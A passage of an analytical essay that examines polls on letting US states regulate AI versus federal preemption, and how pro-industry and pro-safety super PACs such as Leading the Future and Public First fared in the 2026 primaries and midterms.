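| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | Let states pass AI laws or prohibit them | Trump's order, and one reason for each side | Yes | Not mentioned | 57% let them, 24% prohibit |

None of these questions mentions that the moratorium would have removed state laws without replacing them, so opponents of preemption could have asked a question less favorable to it. TechNet's omission is more serious, because its question doesn't mention that states would lose any power.

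### How one voter can give both answers

The clash between the two sides looks sharpest if we leave out people without an opinion. In the June 2025 YouGov survey, 55% opposed the moratorium and 18% supported it, so the share of opponents among people who took a side was

55 / (55 + 18) = 55/73 ≈ 75%

In TechNet's poll two weeks earlier, which had no unsure respondents to remove, 76% wanted a single national policy, so about three quarters of voters apparently agreed with each campaign.

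If both polls describe the electorate accurately, some voters must oppose the moratorium and also prefer a national policy. Only 24% of voters chose state policies in TechNet's poll, while 55% opposed the moratorium. Even if all of the 24% opposed it, at least another 31% of voters opposed it and preferred a national policy. This calculation counts unsure voters as unsure rather than guessing what they would have said.

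The TechNet and YouGov results are consistent because many voters want both levels of government to regulate AI, including 73% in a poll by Common Sense Media and Echelon Insights. For example, a voter in Utah might want Congress to set national safety rules and Utah to keep its own chatbot law. TechNet doesn't offer her that combination. She may well choose the national policy, because fifty separate policies with no national one would leave out the national safety rules. When YouGov asks about stopping states from regulating, she says no, because that would take away the Utah law.

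TechNet's own questionnaire encouraged people to think that they could have both national standards and state laws. Before the final choice, 70% of the June respondents agreed with a statement that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". They then had no reason to think that choosing a national policy meant voiding state laws. TechNet can fairly claim from the final choice that most voters prefer a common national policy to fifty separate ones, but not that they support preemption.

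### Who should be responsible for AI?

Polls on who should be in charge of AI give some support to TechNet's preference for federal oversight, depending on how many choices they offer. Fox News's pollsters interviewed 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025, starting the day after Trump signed his order. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

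In May 2026 Fox asked voters how much responsibility the industry, the federal government and state governments should each have. Balara reports that 54% gave a great deal to the industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to state governments. Those shares add up to 144%, so at least 22% of voters gave a great deal of responsibility to more than one of the three. The federal government's 12-point lead over the states is evidence that voters see AI as a national matter first. But the 61% who did not give the states a great deal of responsibility may still have wanted them to have some.

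The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring 2026 survey found a wider gap. Asked who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% of adults said the federal government and 15% the states, while 33% were not sure. Republicans also preferred federal leadership, by 48% to 15%, though their party has often supported states' rights. Public Citizen reported in a memo that 53% of voters in the Echelon poll trusted state and local leaders more than "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI appropriately. The two results may be compatible, because few people admire politicians in Congress, and someone can distrust them and still think that a national problem needs a national law.

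Carson therefore can't claim that voters prefer state regulation to federal regulation. He doesn't need to, since he also wants binding federal rules. He and TechNet disagree about whether states should be allowed to act before Congress does, and whether they should be allowed to go further than federal law afterwards.

### What if Congress offered a replacement?

Demand Progress tested the second of these points in its November 2025 poll. It asked 1,529 of its respondents to choose between a single national standard, which states could not add to, and a federal minimum, which they could. Respondents preferred the federal minimum by 53% to 34%. This is the fairest test of preemption in these polls, because both options include national rules and the wording makes clear what states would lose.

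Unlike voters overall, Republicans preferred the single standard, by 46% to 38%. If they made up about a third of the respondents, the margin of error on that 8-point gap is also about 8 points, so they may have been evenly divided. The question also followed several about a dispute between Republicans and Democrats over the defence bill, which probably reminded Republicans of their party's position. When Demand Progress then described a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies, Republicans favoured letting states add their own rules by 44% to 40%, and voters as a whole did so by 56% to 31%. Republicans' views on this seem weakly held, and a modest change of wording can shift them.

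Other polls by opponents of preemption add less evidence than their headlines suggest. The Tech Oversight Project polled Obernolte's and Trahan's districts in May 2026, before their draft became public. Its release, *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), reports that 56% of 866 likely voters in his district and 63% of 637 in hers opposed weakening state laws on catastrophic risk. Few people would favour "weakening" protection against a catastrophe, and the release doesn't mention telling respondents what federal protection they would get in return. The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that preemption was the least popular of the federal ideas it tested.

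The Institute for Family Studies tested more carefully whether the issue could hurt a politician. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, concentrating on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. Nationally, 62% of voters thought states should be allowed to regulate how businesses and households use AI. In an experiment, they randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether the position made people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Republicans across the country were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws. But in the 17 states where Trump had done best, Republican candidates who took that position lost support, even among voters on their own side. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but Toscano and Stone warn against taking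 people's reports of how they would vote at face value.

The polls support some of Carson's claims better than others. His June 2025 statement that voters support the states' safeguards goes too far, because the national polls mostly measure support for letting states regulate AI, not support for the laws states have passed. He was more careful after the Senate vote, when he condemned freezing state laws *without a serious replacement*. He can fairly cite polls showing that most voters oppose a moratorium with no replacement, and that more Republicans oppose it than favour it. To argue against a bill that replaced state laws with strict federal rules, he would have one poll by an allied group, in which Republicans changed sides from one question to the next.

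## Did support for AI rules turn into votes?

Candidates who wanted strict AI rules did well in the 2026 elections, but there is little evidence that the rules won them many votes. Democrats gained seats almost everywhere, and voters' anger about AI was mostly about data centres and jobs. Carson had said in June that ignoring the public's demand for safeguards was now riskier than backing them. The campaign suggests that backing safeguards is usually safe, but there is much less evidence that politicians lost seats by ignoring the demand for them.

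### How much AI mattered to voters

Most voters cared more about other issues than about AI. Blue Rose Research is a firm that measures which messages win support for Democrats. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* ranks AI 29th of 39 issues in importance in late January 2026, though no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous year.

In October, AI was still far from the top of voters' concerns. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue as the most important to their vote. Less than 0.5% named AI or data centres, putting the subject joint 19th, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem, putting it above education. The pollsters asked different questions, so these figures don't show that AI climbed from 29th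 place to 19th.

The exit polls seem to contradict this. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people said this about government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

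Less than 0.5% and 56% can both be right because the first question allows only one answer, while the second lets voters call any number of things important. About half the electorate apparently saw AI as one grievance among several, but hardly anyone saw it as the main one. The 56% also combines AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many people were thinking about safety rules.

Carson responds to the low rankings by saying that politics is "about stitching together intense voters", even if those voters are few. Hashim and colleagues, who quote him, point out that gun safety and abortion have swung elections without being top-five issues for most voters. But in a House race with 300,000 voters, 0.5% is only 1,500 people. They could decide a very close contest, but only if AI changed whom they supported or got them to vote at all.

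### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan reports that Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. In Axios's *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), a spokesman said the network was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

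Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Fairshake built up a huge fund, then spent it punishing candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and rewarding allies in both parties. This can influence even politicians the group never attacks, if they fear being next.

Public First Action and its three super PACs, one of them called Public First, try to remove that fear. By the end of June 2026, the group said it had raised $80 million.

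Carson's side also relies on money from AI. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026), announcing the second gift, says both were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, made a personal gift that the Public First super PAC can spend on campaigns.

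Anthropic's gifts can affect elections despite the limits on them. If Anthropic pays for public education, other donors' money can go to elections. Education can also help candidates who campaign on AI, and Anthropic describes its donation as a way to "raise the salience" of the policy debate.

Public First Action's organisers gave Axios a different account of their funding in June, saying donations had surged because of a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic's first gift was only a quarter of the $80 million. Its two gifts would make up 40% of the total if nobody else gave in the following three weeks, and less otherwise. But outsiders can't check how many of the group's undisclosed donors also made their money from AI.

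Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, is paying for Carson's campaign. That weakens his picture of an industry at odds with the public, though it doesn't make the polls wrong. The rules Anthropic is asking for would let the government block the company's own models, which is some evidence of sincerity, although smaller rivals might find the same rules harder to afford.

Estimates of the networks' election spending depend on the date and on which groups they include. Sledge counts $50.7 million from the two networks in the primaries. In *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, Jenkins (2026) reports that all AI-focused groups together had spent $55.5 million on federal races by mid-August. Stan reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by the end. The last two figures come from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White.

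### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest between the networks was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law.

In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that $1.1 million had been spent against Bores and that Public First Action's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 for him. By the primary, groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $23 million on messages for and against him, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Stan puts the spending at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million. If Stan's figure for spending against Bores is right,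 Sledge's total leaves about $13.2 million for him. By either estimate, Public First spent at least one and a half times as much as its rival.

Bores still lost, finishing second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblymember, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher supported a moratorium on building data centres. Voters had little chance to reject AI rules, since the winner and the runner-up both supported them.

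Leading the Future can't take much credit for Bores's defeat either. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, according to Fortune (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future didn't celebrate. Josh Vlasto, one of its founders, said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

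The backlash theory is plausible, but Calvin's evidence for it is weak. Public First was buying ads supporting Bores while its rival was buying ads attacking him, so his rise could have come from either. He might also have gained because voters were getting to know him. Carson said afterwards that he would welcome another fight like it because it had made AI safety a more prominent issue. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, accused Carson's side of spinning an embarrassing loss.

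Lasher's experience is the better evidence that backing safeguards is safe, because he supported the same law as Bores without attracting the same attacks. The danger seems to be that the industry will make an example of a politician, which it can do to only a few. Carson promised in June that politicians who backed safeguards would not stand alone, and Public First kept that promise to Bores at enormous cost. About 42% of the two networks' primary spending went on him. Public First could not afford to defend many others on that scale.

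In one Republican contest in Utah that week, Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, won his race for the state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned openly against AI super PACs. In another, Congressman Blake Moore beat Karianne Lisonbee, who had attacked him over a huge proposed data centre that he declined to oppose. The results show that Republicans can win after defying the White House on AI, and also after disappointing opponents of data centres.

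### What happened in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands.

Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending for Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money.

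White's account of the competitive races includes both networks. The sums below are hers.

| Race | Network's spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $4.1 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
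| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Four of the five Republicans lost, whichever network had supported or opposed them. Marques lost even though his district had new boundaries that favoured his party. Stan cites Fortune's wider tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. If a candidate's position on AI had mattered more than party, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's, and these results give no sign that they did.

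The best explanation for the sweep has little to do with AI. The Associated Press's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies* (2026) attributes the Republican losses to rising prices. PBS News's *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump. Both articles draw on an AP survey of voters in all 50 states.

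Some winners did campaign hard on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat, won the Michigan Senate seat after calling AI the most important issue. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that El-Sayed wanted a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored an AI bill as a state legislator, beat Evans. Hiscott and Hendrycks add that Tomorrow Together, a group that supports AI and data-centre regulation, won all six races it entered.

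These victories are good evidence that a demanding position on AI doesn't ruin a candidate, but little evidence that it helps, because El-Sayed and Rutinel were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats, and Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group. A better test would compare two similar Democrats in similar districts, only one of whom talked about AI.

Safe seats make a simple count of wins even less useful. White describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which industry groups give fairly small sums to near-certain winners, partly to buy loyalty and partly to improve their own win rates. Sledge found that, as of a few days before the vote, just 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him this was because the industry had realised how unpopular it was. That may be part of the reason, but the primary usually decides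 who wins a safe seat, so a group that wants allies in Congress has reason to spend early anyway.

Curi reports that the two networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on campaigns whose television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. This also makes it hard to treat the results as a vote on AI, since a voter who chooses a candidate because of an advertisement about something else hasn't expressed a view on AI safety. Both networks apparently thought other subjects would win more votes, which doesn't fit well with Carson's claim that politicians now ignore AI at their peril.

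### Data centres and jobs

Voters consistently favoured restrictions when they could decide directly on an issue connected to AI. Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that they took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. Some measures banned new sites, while others paused construction or imposed conditions on it. In the governors' races, the Democrats who won Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

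Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reports that opposition rose from 42% to 63% between December 2025 and the following summer. But people can object to a data centre because of its water use, its noise or their electricity bills without having a view on whether the government should test AI models. A town that votes to keep one out is also making a decision about its own land, and it gives up much less than a country that slows down AI.

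The exit poll shows that even a strong opinion may have little effect on how people vote for Congress. CBS News reports that most Republicans didn't want a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but many of them would probably have done so anyway.

Worries about jobs also go beyond what Carson is asking for, since safety tests and audits wouldn't replace a laid-off worker's income. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 79% of Americans were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. Given a choice, 58% preferred help for those workers, even if it limited technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred incentives for American companies to keep innovating. The firm concluded that discussing regulation and policy details was "missing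 the point" for voters, who wanted to know who was looking out for them.

### What the two sides made of it

Public First called the November results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That fairly describes Leading the Future's results in South Carolina, but it overstates AI's role in the Republicans' nationwide defeat. Pro-industry groups had argued before the vote that people didn't dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups would claim victories they hadn't earned. The polls on how much AI matters to voters mostly support the first point, and the second was a reasonable prediction.

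Still, Leading the Future did badly at its own goal of making opposition to the industry look dangerous. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million left and few examples that would frighten opponents. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

The election may therefore matter to Carson's cause even if AI decided few votes. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry's super PACs, and expects a bill with mandatory testing to pass in the first few months of 2027. Congress would then be acting partly because Democrats had won on other issues and partly because the threat of industry spending had weakened. Carson had predicted a more direct route, in which voters' concern about AI would move Congress.

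### Could AI become a party issue?

Democrats have good reasons to keep using AI against Republicans. Merchant quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In experiments with more than 1,000 videos, Blue Rose Research found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. One of its sample scripts promised a new job, funded by corporations and billionaires, to anyone who lost theirs to AI.

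This is awkward for Carson, whose strategy depends on support from both parties. Voters often follow their party's leaders on matters they haven't thought much about, which for most includes AI testing. If safeguards come to look like part of a Democratic campaign against big business, Republicans who now support them may change their minds. Blue Rose already found a difference between the parties on jobs, with Harris voters preferring help for workers over incentives for companies by 67% to 15%, compared with 50% to 24% among Trump voters.

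AI regulation hasn't become a simple party fight yet. Hashim and colleagues report that a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and that Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Politicians in both parties are competing to look tough on AI companies, so Republican voters have had no clear signal to oppose safety rules.

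That could change quickly if a Democratic Congress sends Trump a bill and he campaigns against it. In its May poll, ARI told Republicans about a testing plan Trump was considering, but it didn't ask what they would think of a testing law he opposed.
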